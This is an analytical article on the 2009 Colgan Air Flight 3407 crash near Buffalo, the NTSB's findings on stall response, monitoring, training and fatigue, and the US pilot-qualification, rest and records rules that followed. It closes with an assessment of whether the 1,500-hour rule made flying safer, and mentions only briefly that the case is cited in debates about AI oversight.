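# Colgan Air Flight 3407, the pilot rules that followed, and their use as a model for AI

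## The crash near Buffalo and what investigators found

Colgan Air Flight 3407 was a scheduled passenger flight from Newark, New Jersey, to Buffalo, New York. On the night of 12 February 2009, it stalled on its approach to Buffalo and crashed into a house in Clarence Center, about five nautical miles from the airport. All 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died. The airplane had no mechanical fault. The autopilot had flown most of the trip. A warning came in time, but the captain did the opposite of what it called for. Congress responded with a 2010 law that led to a much higher flight-hour minimum for new airline pilots. Some people who write about AI cite the case as evidence that anyone who supervises an automated system should first have to prove they can take over from it. Others cite it as a precedent for binding duties on AI providers, the companies that develop AI systems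 and put them on the market, or as a warning that a disaster can lead lawmakers to impose the wrong duty.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces them. Colgan was a regional airline, a smaller carrier that flew short routes under a bigger airline's brand (Continental's, in this case) with its own pilots and FAA certificate. It operated under Part 121, the FAA's rules for scheduled airlines large and small.

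An airline cockpit has a captain, who commands the flight, and a first officer, the second pilot. On each flight, one of them flies and the other monitors, which means running checklists, working the radio and catching the flying pilot's mistakes. On Flight 3407, the captain, aged 47, was flying and the first officer, aged 24, was monitoring. The airplane, a twin-engine Bombardier Q400 turboprop, had an autopilot but no autothrottle, so the captain set engine power by hand even while the autopilot steered.

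### Stalls and stall warnings

A wing stalls when it meets the air at more than a critical angle. The air then stops flowing smoothly over the wing, and lift drops. Speed matters because a slower wing needs a steeper angle to carry the same weight. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. Adding power helps but is not enough on its own.

The Q400 gave its pilots three kinds of warning. A red and black bar on the airspeed display, called the low-speed cue, rose towards the current speed as the margin above a stall shrank. If the speed fell to the top of the bar, a stick shaker vibrated both control columns. If the wing went on to stall, a stick pusher moved the columns forward to bring the nose down. A pilot could overpower the pusher by pulling with 80 pounds of force at first and 66 pounds after that.

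### The last minutes

The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) gives the fullest account of the crash, drawing on the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder. Below 10,000 feet, a regulation called the sterile cockpit rule forbids conversation unrelated to the flight. At about 10:10 p.m., well below that height, the pilots noticed ice on the windshield and wings. The captain said it was the most he had seen in a long time. Neither pilot checked the ice protection settings or the landing speeds. Instead, they talked on and off for just over three minutes about how little icing the first officer had met before joining Colgan, and they fell behind on the checklists.

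The autopilot levelled the airplane at 2,300 feet at about 10:14:30, with the speed near 180 knots. The FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, a summary of the accident, describes the airplane as too high and too fast at this stage. The captain had to slow down quickly. At about 10:16:00 he reduced power nearly to idle. The first officer lowered the landing gear and moved the propeller controls to maximum rpm, which slows the airplane further.

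The autopilot was in a mode that held altitude. As the plane slowed, the autopilot kept adding nose-up trim to stay level, and the nose rose from 3 degrees above the horizon to 9 during the 18 seconds before the warning. The mode did not control speed, which was the captain's job, and he left the power unchanged. The low-speed cue began to climb at 10:16:09, but neither pilot mentioned it. The first officer was busy with the landing gear, a change of radio frequency, a signal to the flight attendants and the flaps, all of which drew her eyes away from the airspeed display. The NTSB could not establish where the captain was looking.

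At 10:16:27 the stick shaker activated at 131 knots and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The wings were level and the airplane was not close to stalling. The forces on the control column were probably under 2 pounds, so the airplane was not pulling hard against the controls when the captain took over. Within a second he pulled back with 37 pounds of force. He also added power, but less than the procedure required.

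The pull caused the stall. When a pilot pulls up, the wing has to carry more than the airplane's weight, in this case about 1.4 times as much. Stall speed rises with the square root of that load, so it increased by a factor of about 1.18. The NTSB put the margin between the warning and a stall at 20 to 22 knots, which implies a stall speed in level flight of roughly 110 knots. The pull raised that to about 130 knots, and the airplane had by then slowed to 125.

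The left wing dropped to 45 degrees. Seven seconds after the first warning, the stick pusher fired, and the captain pulled against it with 41 pounds of force. At about the same moment, the first officer retracted the flaps, the surfaces on the wing that add lift at low speed. The captain had not asked her to, and she told him only afterwards. The wing had already stalled, and retracting the flaps raised its stall speed. The airplane rolled right until its wings were past vertical. The pusher fired again at 10:16:40, and the captain pulled with 90 pounds. It fired a third time at 10:16:50, and he pulled with 160. The recording ends at about 10:16:54, some 27 seconds after the shaker started, and neither pilot said anything about airspeed in that time.

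The NTSB interpreted the captain's control inputs as the result of startle and confusion. It also considered whether the crew was trying to recover from a tailplane stall, in which ice on the tail causes the tailplane to stall instead of the wing. Colgan had shown its pilots a NASA video about this condition. The recovery is to pull back and reduce the flaps, and the crew did both. The NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was attempting this recovery on purpose, because the symptoms described in the video were absent, he had never practised the manoeuvre, and he did not mention a tailplane stall aloud. It left open the possibility that the first officer, who had watched the video less than a month earlier, was attempting it.

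### Two settings that disagreed

The shaker fired earlier than the crew had any reason to expect, because they had told the airplane two different things about ice.

Q400 crews got their landing speeds by datalink from a contractor's computer. If the crew typed the keyword "icing", or another for ice picked up en route, the computer added 20 knots for the flap setting they planned to use. The first officer typed neither. The computer returned 118 knots, the speed for a wing free of ice, and the captain accepted it. But a switch above the captain's seat was set to its icing position, which raised the speed at which the stick shaker, the stall warning, would activate by about 15 knots. The crew were therefore slowing towards a target speed 13 knots below the one that would set off the stall warning.

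| Speed (knots) | What it was |
|---|---|
| 138 | Landing speed the computer would have given for icing |
| 131 | Speed at which the shaker fired |
| 118 | Landing speed the crew set, for a wing without ice |
| about 116 | Where the shaker would have fired with the switch off |
| about 110 | Implied stall speed in level flight |

The airplane could have flown safely at 118 knots with the small amount of ice it was carrying, so ice did not cause the crash. According to the NTSB, neither pilot took the switch's setting into account when the warning went off.

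A month later, another Colgan crew forgot the same switch on approach to Burlington, Vermont, and the shaker went off at about 130 knots. The captain pushed forward and added full power, and the warning stopped within five seconds. The comparison is imperfect because she was flying by hand and didn't have to take over from an autopilot. Still, the incident suggests that the mismatch was a flaw in how Colgan ran its approaches that could affect other crews, and that a pilot with ordinary skills could recover from it.

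### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the captain's inappropriate response to the activation of the stick shaker". It named four contributing factors: the crew's failure to monitor their airspeed against the rising low-speed cue, their breach of the sterile cockpit rule, the captain's failure to manage the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing and managing airspeed on approaches in icing conditions. Three of these factors concern the two pilots, but the NTSB spread the blame much more widely in its 46 numbered findings.

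Several of the findings are about monitoring. The instruments showed the problem clearly and early enough for the pilots to respond, but both missed it. In a 1994 study of 37 major accidents involving crew error, the board had already found poor monitoring or cross-checking in 31. Colgan discussed monitoring in some of its guidance but gave pilots no specific training in it.

The findings on stall training reflect worst on the system that had passed these pilots as fit to fly. Airlines trained crews to recover from the approach to a stall, never from a full one. Pilots were tested on losing as little altitude as possible, which taught them to add power and hold the nose roughly where it was. They also knew the exercise was coming, and they flew it by hand. Neither the captain nor the first officer had ever practised a sudden autopilot disconnect with a stall warning already going. Colgan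 did not consistently demonstrate the stick pusher to its Q400 pilots, and one of the airline's check airmen (pilots who test other pilots) estimated that about 75 percent of those who were shown it in the simulator tried to override it. That is one man's estimate, but it makes the captain's reaction seem much less unusual. Investigators found that his inputs were inconsistent with his training, but also that the training had not prepared him. Both can be true, because he had learned enough to deal with the shaker but very little that would help once the wing had stalled.

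The captain had failed his first attempt at four FAA flight tests, in 1991, 2002, 2004 and 2007, and Colgan had graded him unsatisfactory on a routine check in 2006. When he applied to the airline in 2005, he disclosed only one of the three failures he had by then. A Colgan vice president testified that the captain would have lost his job if the airline had known the full truth. Colgan could have asked for his consent to get the FAA's records but didn't. His earlier training file, from a Florida academy, contained notes such as "airspeed 10 knots below Vref crossing threshold" (Vref is the landing reference speed) and an unsatisfactory mark for an approach to a stall. Colgan's electronic records held too little detail for anyone to see a trend.

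One such failure means little, since 28.5 percent of applicants for an original commercial certificate failed in 2008. The FAA had told the NTSB in 2005 that even multiple failures showed no correlation with pilots' accident records. Colleagues who had flown with the captain that winter called him competent, and the check airman who tested him on the Q400 rated him well above average in the simulator. The NTSB nonetheless concluded that the captain had never built a sound foundation in instrument flying, and that nobody had properly addressed this weakness.

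Investigators found that Colgan's procedures allowed the two speed settings to disagree. The company's checklists did not require crews to compare the landing speed with the position of the switch, and its simulator sessions did not use the icing position.

The FAA's oversight also drew criticism. Colgan had bought 15 Q400s and hired about 200 pilots in roughly a year, yet investigators found no sign that the FAA had enlarged its inspection team. The principal inspector trained on the Q400 at the same time as the airline's first crews. In 2006 the FAA had advised airlines to set up remedial programmes for pilots who kept failing checks, but airlines were free to ignore the advice, and the inspector testified that he was unaware of it. The NTSB did not find that the FAA's oversight records showed any deficiency directly tied to the crash, so the FAA's oversight is better read as a missed chance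 to identify the captain's problems than as a cause of the crash.

Findings 16 and 17 concern the cockpit's design. The Q400's airspeed display had no amber band above the red one, and its digits went straight from white to red. The Boeing 747-400 and 777 already had such a band. The Q400 also gave no audible alert before the stick shaker, so a pilot who was looking elsewhere had no warning until the shaker activated. In 2003 the board had asked the FAA to study low-airspeed alerts and require them if feasible, but more than six years later the FAA had not done so. These two findings matter as much as those about the captain for understanding how people supervise automation, because the autopilot was pitching the nose up to hold altitude and the only signs that the airplane was getting too slow were visual.

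### Hours and sleep

Both pilots had far more experience on the night than when Colgan hired them.

| Flight hours | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| When Colgan hired them | 618 | 1,470 |
| Total on the night of the crash | 3,379 | 2,244 |
| In turbine-powered airplanes | 3,051 | 774 |
| On the Q400 | 111 | 774 |

Both pilots had passed 1,500 flight hours well before the crash. The captain held an airline transport pilot (ATP) certificate, the highest US pilot licence, which normally requires 1,500 hours, and the first officer held the lower commercial certificate. She had 774 hours of turbine time, all on the Q400, which some accounts mistakenly give as her total.

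Neither pilot had slept properly. The captain lived near Tampa and commuted to Newark by air. He appears to have spent the night before the flight in Colgan's crew room, a lounge with couches and recliners where company policy forbade sleeping overnight. He logged into a company computer at 9:51 p.m., 3:10 a.m. and 7:26 a.m., so he could have slept for no more than about five hours at a stretch, and he had been awake for at least 15 hours when the plane crashed. The first officer had flown from Seattle overnight on two cargo flights, changing in Memphis. She slept for perhaps three and a half hours on board and said in a text message that she had then napped for six hours on a recliner. On the voice recording, she said she had grossed $15,800 the previous year. Neither pilot kept a room near the airport. Of Colgan's 137 Newark pilots, 93 described themselves as commuters.

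The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but that it could not determine how much this contributed to the crash. Deborah Hersman, the board's chairman, moved to add fatigue as a fifth contributing factor and lost the vote 2 to 1. The report's argument against her is that the pilots' errors could have had other causes. Rested pilots make the same errors, the Burlington crew had missed the same cues, and the captain had a history of performing poorly on tests. Both pilots were also talkative and engaged throughout the flight.

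Hersman replied, in a statement attached to the report, that the board did not hold other factors to this standard. It had listed the breach of the sterile cockpit rule as contributing, although the chatter had stopped about two minutes before the trouble began and no one could measure its effect either. In earlier accidents, including a 1999 collision between a truck and a train at Bourbonnais, Illinois, the board had cited fatigue while admitting that it could not say how much difference fatigue had made. She wrote that a captain can be both a poor performer and fatigued. Her charge of inconsistency is hard to answer, but it doesn't establish that a rested captain would have pushed the control column instead of pulling it, and the evidence cannot settle that question.

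### What the board asked for

The NTSB issued 25 new recommendations to the FAA and repeated three earlier ones. None of the 28 included a minimum number of flight hours. The board wanted airlines to train pilots to handle full stalls that come as a surprise and begin with an autopilot disconnect, to give them simulator time with the stick pusher, and to use simulators that accurately reproduce how a stalled airplane behaves. It also wanted detailed training records to follow pilots from one employer to the next, and it repeated its call for airlines to obtain records of an applicant's failed flight tests before hiring. Other recommendations covered amber speed bands, audible low-speed alerts, leadership courses for new captains, fatigue among commuting pilots, and closer FAA inspection of fast-growing airlines.

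Colgan raised its hiring minimum on its own initiative, requiring new pilots to have 1,000 flight hours from 30 April 2009. It had required 600 when it hired the captain. Among the board's members, Vice Chairman Christopher Hart came closest to addressing who should be allowed into an airline cockpit, but he focused on tests. He complained that the civilian system did not distinguish between a pilot who passed the first time and one who passed on the ninth attempt, and said it needed a better way to weed people out.

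## How the crash became law, 2009 to 2014

The NTSB announced its findings on 2 February 2010. By then the House of Representatives had voted to require new airline first officers to hold the same certificate as captains. The NTSB never asked for the 1,500-hour minimum, the best-known part of the law that followed.

Congress began with hearings, including one by the Senate's aviation subcommittee on 10 June 2009 (U.S. Senate, *Aviation Safety*, 2010). Byron Dorgan, the chairman, pointed out that passengers see only a brand name on the plane and cannot tell whether a major or a regional airline is flying them. He asked whether they could expect the same experience and judgement in either cockpit. Kay Bailey Hutchison noted that some large airlines exceeded the required standards, and wondered whether the legal minimum should rise towards theirs. Randolph Babbitt, who had become head of the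 FAA nine days earlier, told the senators that regional carriers had been subject to the same rules as the majors since the mid-1990s.

Some of the victims' parents had met Babbitt and Senator Jim DeMint before the hearing. According to DeMint, they wanted to know whether the government would act on the NTSB's eventual recommendations or make the same mistakes again. Dorgan submitted written questions to Babbitt for the families, on behalf of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. DeMint also suggested that privacy rules might be keeping airlines from seeing the records they were being criticized for not checking.

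The FAA took some steps without waiting for a law. It inspected 85 airlines to see whether they gave extra training to pilots who failed checks, and by January 2010 all of them had at least part of a system for doing so. It also set up a fatigue committee of pilots, airlines and scientists, which reported in September 2009.

### Where the 1,500 hours came from

The 1,500-hour figure came from the existing licensing rules. Captains already needed an airline transport pilot (ATP) certificate, which required 1,500 flight hours. First officers needed only a commercial certificate, which a pilot could earn with about 250 hours, or 190 at some approved schools. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3371* (2009), which Jerry Costello introduced on 29 July with senior members of both parties, extended the ATP requirement to first officers. Costello's press release, summarised in Littler's *House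 Committee Approves Bill That Would Require Airlines to Impose Stricter Safety*, presented this as a rise from 250 hours to 1,500.

The House passed the bill in October by 409 votes to 11. AIN's *House duty/fatigue bill passes by wide margin* (2009) noted a provision that let the FAA count some academic training. The families' allies later complained that the provision was a late addition and did not reflect what Congress wanted.

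The fullest case for the hours requirement is in two dissents printed in the FAA's expert report *First Officer Qualifications Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (September 2010). The National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation, a group of victims' relatives, crash survivors and industry professionals, argued that a first officer who has to take command will probably do so in an emergency, and so needs to be as well qualified as the captain. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations, which represented 28,000 pilots, argued that judgement comes from exposure to unpredictable conditions, and that pilots cannot gain it in a simulator because they are never in danger there.

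The alliance also said that regional first officers started on $17,000 to $19,000 a year, and that airlines could attract experienced pilots by offering $40,000 or $60,000. CAPA pointed to Southwest Airlines, which required 2,500 hours and had no passenger fatalities in over 38 years. This is weak evidence, because Southwest also required 1,000 hours in command and a qualification on the Boeing 737. Neither dissent addressed the fact that both pilots of Flight 3407 had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed.

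The largest pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), welcomed the House bill. Its president, John Prater, said in Centre for Aviation's *Airline Pilot Training Bill's Passage "Momentous"* (2009) that every airline would now have an incentive to hire the best-qualified candidates. Trescott's *New Air Safety Bill* (2009) quoted the president of the regional airlines' trade association promising to work with everyone on the new requirements. The trade association later said that its members' first officers averaged more than 3,200 hours, but that average doesn't show how experienced new recruits were. At the regional carrier Atlantic Southeast Airlines, recruits from structured training programmes in 2007 and 2008 had a median of about 625 hours, and at least one had only 200.

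NATA, a trade body for aviation businesses, was more doubtful in *House Passes Aviation Safety Bill* (2009). It worried that some requirements did not adequately address the regional safety problems the bill was meant to solve.

### What Congress ordered

In March 2010, the Senate and House passed different versions of a larger FAA bill, and the House version included H.R. 3371 (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The two chambers had not settled their differences by the end of July, when the taxes that fund the aviation system were about to lapse. Congress put the safety measures into a bill extending those taxes for two months. The House passed it on 29 July and the Senate on 30 July, and President Obama signed it on 1 August.

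The U.S. Congress's *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010* gave the FAA little discretion over pilot certificates. Section 216 required the agency to write a rule making every Part 121 pilot hold an ATP certificate. Even if the agency missed its deadlines, the requirement would apply three years after the law was enacted, which the FAA took to be 2 August 2013.

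Section 217 set a minimum of 1,500 flight hours for the certificate. It let the FAA credit specific academic courses towards that total, but only if the agency determined that they would "enhance safety more than" requiring the full hours. It also required training for icing, high altitude and working in a two-pilot crew.

Much of the rest of the law followed the NTSB more closely. Section 208 ordered rules on stall training and on remedial training for pilots who struggle. Section 212 ordered new duty limits based on the best available science, and a study of pilot commuting. Section 203 ordered a database of pilots' records. Other sections required leadership training for new captains and yearly inspections of regional carriers, and made ticket sellers tell buyers which airline would operate their flight.

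The Act did not address cockpit equipment, including the amber speed bands and audible low-speed alerts that the NTSB had requested. Section 216 required the FAA to make airlines screen applicants for skill and aptitude. The agency used its new certificate and experience requirements to meet that mandate and did not create a separate screening test.

### The first officer committee

In February 2010 the FAA asked the public what qualifications first officers should need, and in July it chartered an expert committee to advise it. Nine organisations took part, and a vice president of the Regional Airline Association chaired the committee. About two weeks after the charter, Congress set the 1,500-hour minimum. When the committee reported on 28 September, the main question left was how much credit toward those hours a pilot could get for training.

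The majority proposed a special certificate for first officers that would nominally require 1,500 hours, but a pilot would have to fly only 500 of them and could make up the rest with credits. A graduate of an accredited four-year flight programme, for example, would receive 350 credits. Qualifying as a flight instructor would add 100, an instrument instructor rating 50, and a jet course leading to a type rating (a qualification on one model of airplane) 250. A graduate with all of these who had flown 500 hours, including 250 spent teaching, would reach 1,500 because the teaching hours would count twice.

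The committee reasoned that some flight hours prepare pilots better than others. It thought towing banners in a single-engine airplane does little to prepare someone for an airline cockpit, so a pilot could reach 1,500 hours that way and still not be ready. CAPA disagreed even about banner towing, saying that flying small airplanes near their limits builds excellent airmanship.

The majority relied on a study of 2,156 pilots whom six regional airlines hired between 2005 and 2009. Those who did best in initial training had flight degrees, had worked as instructors, and had between 500 and 1,000 flight hours. CAPA replied that passing a training course shows how people respond to training, not how they cope with bad weather on a real flight. That objection is fair, but the dissenters had no data showing that 1,500 hours produced the judgement they wanted.

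The alliance noted that graduates of accredited flight schools typically left with about 500 hours, which matched the committee's minimum, and did not think this was a coincidence. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association supported credits but objected to how the committee distributed them. A pilot who learned from an independent instructor got no credits for basic training, and one from a small approved school got 50.

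All the members did agree that first officers should have a type rating, better knowledge and flying skills, and experience in multi-engine turbine airplanes with two pilots.

### The rule of July 2013

The FAA was supposed to propose its rule by January 2011 and finish it by August 2012. It published the proposal in February 2012. The final rule, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), was published on 15 July 2013, about two weeks before the default would have applied. It took effect the same day, with compliance due by 1 August.

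First officers now needed either a full ATP certificate or a new restricted one.

| Route to the right-hand seat | Minimum flight hours | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATP certificate | 1,500 | 23 |
| Restricted, military-trained | 750 | 21 |
| Restricted, bachelor's degree in aviation | 1,000 | 21 |
| Restricted, associate's degree in aviation | 1,250 | 21 |
| Restricted, none of the above | 1,500 | 21 |

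A restricted certificate lets its holder serve as a first officer but not as a captain, and not on flights that need more than two pilots. The lowest minimum for civilians was 1,000 hours, twice the committee's 500. The FAA used the discretion section 217 gave it, but much more cautiously than its advisers wanted.

The minimum flight hours get most of the attention, but the rule also required candidates to have 50 hours in multi-engine airplanes. From August 2014, they also had to take a new course before the written ATP test, with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. First officers needed a type rating for the airplane they would fly. New captains needed 1,000 hours of airline experience, up to 500 of which could come from military flying in command. Total hours and the certificate were no longer enough for promotion to captain, so this requirement affected who could command a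 flight more directly than the first officer minimum did.

### Part 117: duty and rest

The NTSB made its first aviation recommendations on fatigue in 1972. The FAA proposed new duty and rest limits in 1995, but industry groups objected over cost and evidence, and the agency never finalized the rule (FAA, 2010). It withdrew the proposal in November 2009. The 2010 Act gave the FAA one year to issue a final rule, and the agency published *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) five months late, in January 2012. The FAA later corrected the rule's effective date to 4 January 2014.

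Under the old rules, the FAA said, pilots could in effect work up to 16 hours a day regardless of the time of day. Part 117 limits the "flight duty period", which runs from reporting for work until the airplane parks after the last flight. The limit depends on when the pilot starts, because people are sleepiest between about 2 and 6 a.m., and on the number of flights, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding part of the job. These are some of the limits, in hours, for an ordinary two-pilot crew:

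| Start time | 1 flight | 3 flights | 5 flights | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4:00 to 4:59 a.m. | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 6:00 to 6:59 a.m. | 13 | 12 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 5:00 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 11:00 to 11:59 p.m. | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose a regional pilot who is used to local time reports at 6:30 a.m. for five short flights. The table limits the duty period to 11.5 hours, so the airline must schedule the last airplane to park by 6:00 p.m. A separate limit for that start time caps flying at nine hours. If unforecast weather causes a delay before take-off, the captain and the airline can extend the duty period by up to two hours, to 8:00 p.m. They can use an extension of more than 30 minutes only once before the pilot's next long break.

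Suppose the day runs to plan and the airline releases the pilot at 6:30 p.m., after some paperwork. The pilot must get at least 10 hours off, so the next duty cannot start before 4:30 a.m. That time must include an opportunity for eight uninterrupted hours of sleep. If the hotel is an hour and a quarter away, travel both ways leaves only seven and a half hours for sleep. The pilot must then tell the airline and cannot report until the rest is long enough. Starting at 4:30 a.m. also cuts the duty limit for another five-flight day to nine hours.

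Other limits are meant to stop tiredness from building up over weeks. A pilot can have at most 60 hours of flight duty in any seven days and 190 in any 28, and must have 30 consecutive hours free of duty every seven days. Pilots can fly at most 100 hours in any 28 days and 1,000 in any 365. They can normally work no more than three nights in a row, or five if they get a proper rest break during each one.

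The final fatigue rule made compliance voluntary for cargo airlines. The FAA's original proposal had covered them, and the NTSB supported a single standard because human fatigue is the same whatever the airplane carries. Cargo companies objected that a crash of one of their flights would mostly destroy property. The FAA then calculated that covering them would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth at most about $33 million. The exemption was therefore an economic judgement based on how many people a crash would kill, not on any finding that cargo pilots tire more slowly. ALPA (2021) still called it unfortunate in its guide to the rule.

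Part 117 also addresses the circumstances of Flight 3407 less directly than its history suggests. It requires pilots to report for duty rested and to state before each flight that they are fit to fly, and it forbids airlines to use a pilot who reports being too tired. But it doesn't limit commuting. A pilot could still commute across the country overnight, as the first officer of Flight 3407 did, and the rule would depend on her to admit that she was unfit to fly.

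### Stall training and pilot records

The training rule most directly addressed what had gone wrong in the cockpit. The FAA had proposed an overhaul of airline training on 12 January 2009, a month before the crash, and revised the proposal in 2011 in response to the Act. In August 2012 it issued guidance on training for stalls and the stick pusher. The binding rule, the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), followed in November 2013.

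Pilots would now have to practise in a simulator how to recover from full stalls and stick pusher activation. They would also practise slow flight by hand, unreliable airspeed readings and recovery from upsets, meaning unusual airplane attitudes. Airlines would have to include monitoring in their realistic training scenarios, and track and retrain pilots who kept failing. The FAA concluded that the accident "would likely have been mitigated" if the crew had completed the new stall and upset training. Although made in hindsight, that judgement is well grounded, since neither pilot had ever practised the situation that led to the crash.

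The rule took effect on 12 March 2014, but airlines had five more years to comply with most of the training requirements, partly because the FAA had to start another rulemaking to set standards for how accurately simulators reproduced a full stall.

The records database took longest. Section 203 required it to hold failed flight tests, training records and examiners' comments for the pilot's lifetime. Airlines would have to check it before letting a new pilot fly. With such a system, Colgan would have seen the failures its captain left off his application. The alliance credited the families of Flight 3407 with working hard to get the records provisions passed. By November 2013 the FAA had only begun the rulemaking. It published the final rule in June 2021, and the database fully replaced the old system of record requests in September 2024.

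| Problem | Act's deadline for a final rule | When the answer applied | Wait after the NTSB's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officers' certificates and hours (not an NTSB request) | August 2012, with a default in August 2013 | August 2013 | 3 years 6 months |
| Fatigue | August 2011 | January 2014 | 3 years 11 months |
| Stalls, monitoring and remedial training | August 2013 | March 2019 for most training | 9 years 1 month |
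| Pilots' records | None | September 2024 for the full database | 14 years 7 months |

The Act's wording explains part of this pattern. The certificate requirement would apply even if the FAA had not finished its work, and it took effect on time. For the records database, Congress told the agency to begin within 90 days but set no deadline for the final rule. Difficulty also mattered, since checking a pilot's certificate is far easier than rebuilding simulators or collecting decades of records from hundreds of employers.

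## Whether the 1,500-hour rule made flying safer

ALPA, the pilots' union, credits the 1,500-hour rule with nearly ending deaths in US airline accidents. ALPA staff writer Perkinson (2026) says in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* that nearly 1,100 people died in such accidents in the 20 years before the change, and that the fatality rate then fell by 99.8 percent between 2010 and 2024.

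A fall of that size from 1,100 leaves about two deaths, which matches the actual record. One of the few people killed was a passenger on a PenAir flight that ran off the runway at Unalaska, Alaska, in 2019. According to Werfelman, in *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?*, the NTSB blamed that accident mainly on miswired wheel sensors and partly on the pilots' decision to land with too strong a tailwind. The count stops just before the January 2025 collision near Washington.

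The weak point in Perkinson's argument is its starting date of 2010, when Congress passed the law. Airlines could keep using first officers without an ATP certificate until August 2013, so if the rule caused the improvement, most of it should have come after that.

### When the crashes stopped

CBS News, in *The 2009 Colgan Air disaster became a turning point for U.S. aviation*, counts Flight 3407 as the 14th fatal crash of a US airliner in 15 years. The NTSB's *Accidents Involving Passenger Fatalities* lists 17 accidents for the same period, excluding the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Three of the 17 accidents killed only one or two passengers, and without them the total is also 14.

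Fourteen crashes in 15 years is an average of 0.93 a year. At that rate, there would have been about four more in the roughly four and a half years between the Colgan crash and August 2013, but there were none. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a gap that long is about 1.5 percent.

But the crash rate was already falling. Only five of the 17 accidents came after 2001. At the pace of 2002 to early 2009, one would expect about three more crashes before the rule took effect, and the chance of seeing none is about 4 percent. On either calculation, the improvement almost certainly began before the rule did. The NTSB's *Aviation Data & Stats*, which also covers cargo airlines, lists no major accidents in 2011 or 2012, compared with 12 from 2004 to 2008.

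A defender of the rule could argue that hiring standards rose before the deadline, which may explain part of the later record. Colgan raised its own minimum within three months of the crash, and from August 2010 every airline knew that its first officers would need an ATP certificate. ALPA also told the FAA in 2012 that thousands of qualified pilots were on furlough, so airlines that were hiring could be choosy. But this doesn't explain the first 18 months after the crash, when there was no law to prepare for. The FAA estimated from a 2010 survey that 85 percent of regional first officers still had no ATP certificate. Some of them would have had the required hours, but the survey gives little sign that airlines had already replaced their crews.

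The dates don't fit the other big reforms either. The new rest limits took effect in January 2014, and airlines had until 2019 to comply with most of the stall training rule. A longer decline in risk fits the dates better. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), credits that fall to a joint government and industry safety team, along with new aircraft, regulations and other work. It also says that voluntary reports from airline employees contributed significantly to the industry's safety record.

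None of this shows that the rule had no effect, because crashes are now so rare that another safe decade would look much the same with or without it.

### The FAA's own figures

When the FAA published its rule in 2013, it separated the costs that Congress had imposed from those the agency had added. Its estimates cover 20 years and are in 2010 dollars.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cost of requiring first officers to hold an ATP certificate | 6,374 |
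| Benefit of that requirement | "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" |
| Savings from credits and a lower minimum age | 2,309 |
| Cost of the new ATP course and type ratings | 313 |
| Safety benefit of the course and type ratings | 577 |

Nearly all of the $6.4 billion comes from the 1,500 hours. The written and flight tests account for only $30 million.

The credits save money because they get pilots into airline jobs sooner. The FAA assumed that a pilot outside the airlines could fly about 500 hours a year, so a graduate who qualifies at 1,000 hours saves about a year and a military pilot who qualifies at 750 saves 18 months. Credits for four-year degrees save $972 million, those for military training $547 million and those for two-year degrees $490 million. The other $300 million comes from letting pilots with 1,500 hours start at 21 instead of 23.

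The FAA expected the new training's benefits to exceed its costs, but only narrowly at the scheduled airlines, where it estimated $292 million in benefits and $280 million in costs. Most of the expected surplus came from charter and commuter operators, whose captains must take the same course to get their certificates.

To estimate the benefits, the FAA's accident investigators identified 31 airline accidents between 2001 and 2010 that the new requirements might have prevented. In their analysis for the proposed rule, only seven of the 31 involved a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours, and the investigators traced those seven to problems that the new course and type ratings address. Even crediting the certificate requirement alone with preventing the low-hour accidents, the FAA estimated the benefit at just $16 million.

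This may not settle the question. The requirement was going to become law whatever the FAA found, so the agency did not need to show that it was worth the money. The investigators also gave their highest scores to three accidents in which neither pilot met the new experience minimums, and concluded that more experience would have affected the outcome. But those minimums include the 1,000 airline hours that new captains need, so the scores do not show that the first officer rule alone would have helped.

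A modest safety benefit would not cover the cost of the certificate requirement, which is about $4.1 billion even after the credits. The FAA valued a life at $8.9 million in 2010, rising to $10.7 million by 2032. Leaving aside injuries and wrecked airplanes, the requirement would have to prevent between 380 and 460 deaths in 20 years to break even. At the rate of 2002 to early 2009, airline accidents would have killed about 390 passengers in that time, so the requirement would have to prevent nearly all of those deaths.

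### Studies of flight hours and performance

There are very few crashes from which to judge whether low-hour pilots are more dangerous. In *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues examined 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010, comparing the 34 in which the NTSB cited the pilots' performance as a factor with the 16 in which it did not. Only two first officers had fewer than 1,500 hours (1,096 and 1,420), and both were in accidents where the pilots' performance was not cited. The researchers concluded that their findings did not support the 1,500-hour requirement.

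Two pilots are too few to support that conclusion. The researchers report a statistically significant difference, but their test is unreliable with numbers this small. If the two low-hour first officers had been distributed at random among the 50 accidents, both would have been in the group of 16 about one time in ten. The study also compares accidents only with other accidents. Boss and colleagues had no data on how much low-hour pilots flew, which they would have needed to tell whether those pilots crash more often. They thought it highly likely that few low-hour pilots were flying for airlines at all.

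One of their results could support the other side. First officers without an ATP certificate were in 3 of the 31 accidents up to 2000 and in 9 of the 19 after that, a rise from 10 to 47 percent. Again, nobody knows how many such pilots were flying in either decade. The FAA's survey put their share in 2010 at 85 percent at regional airlines and 15 percent at major and cargo airlines, so the 47 percent may only reflect how common such pilots were.

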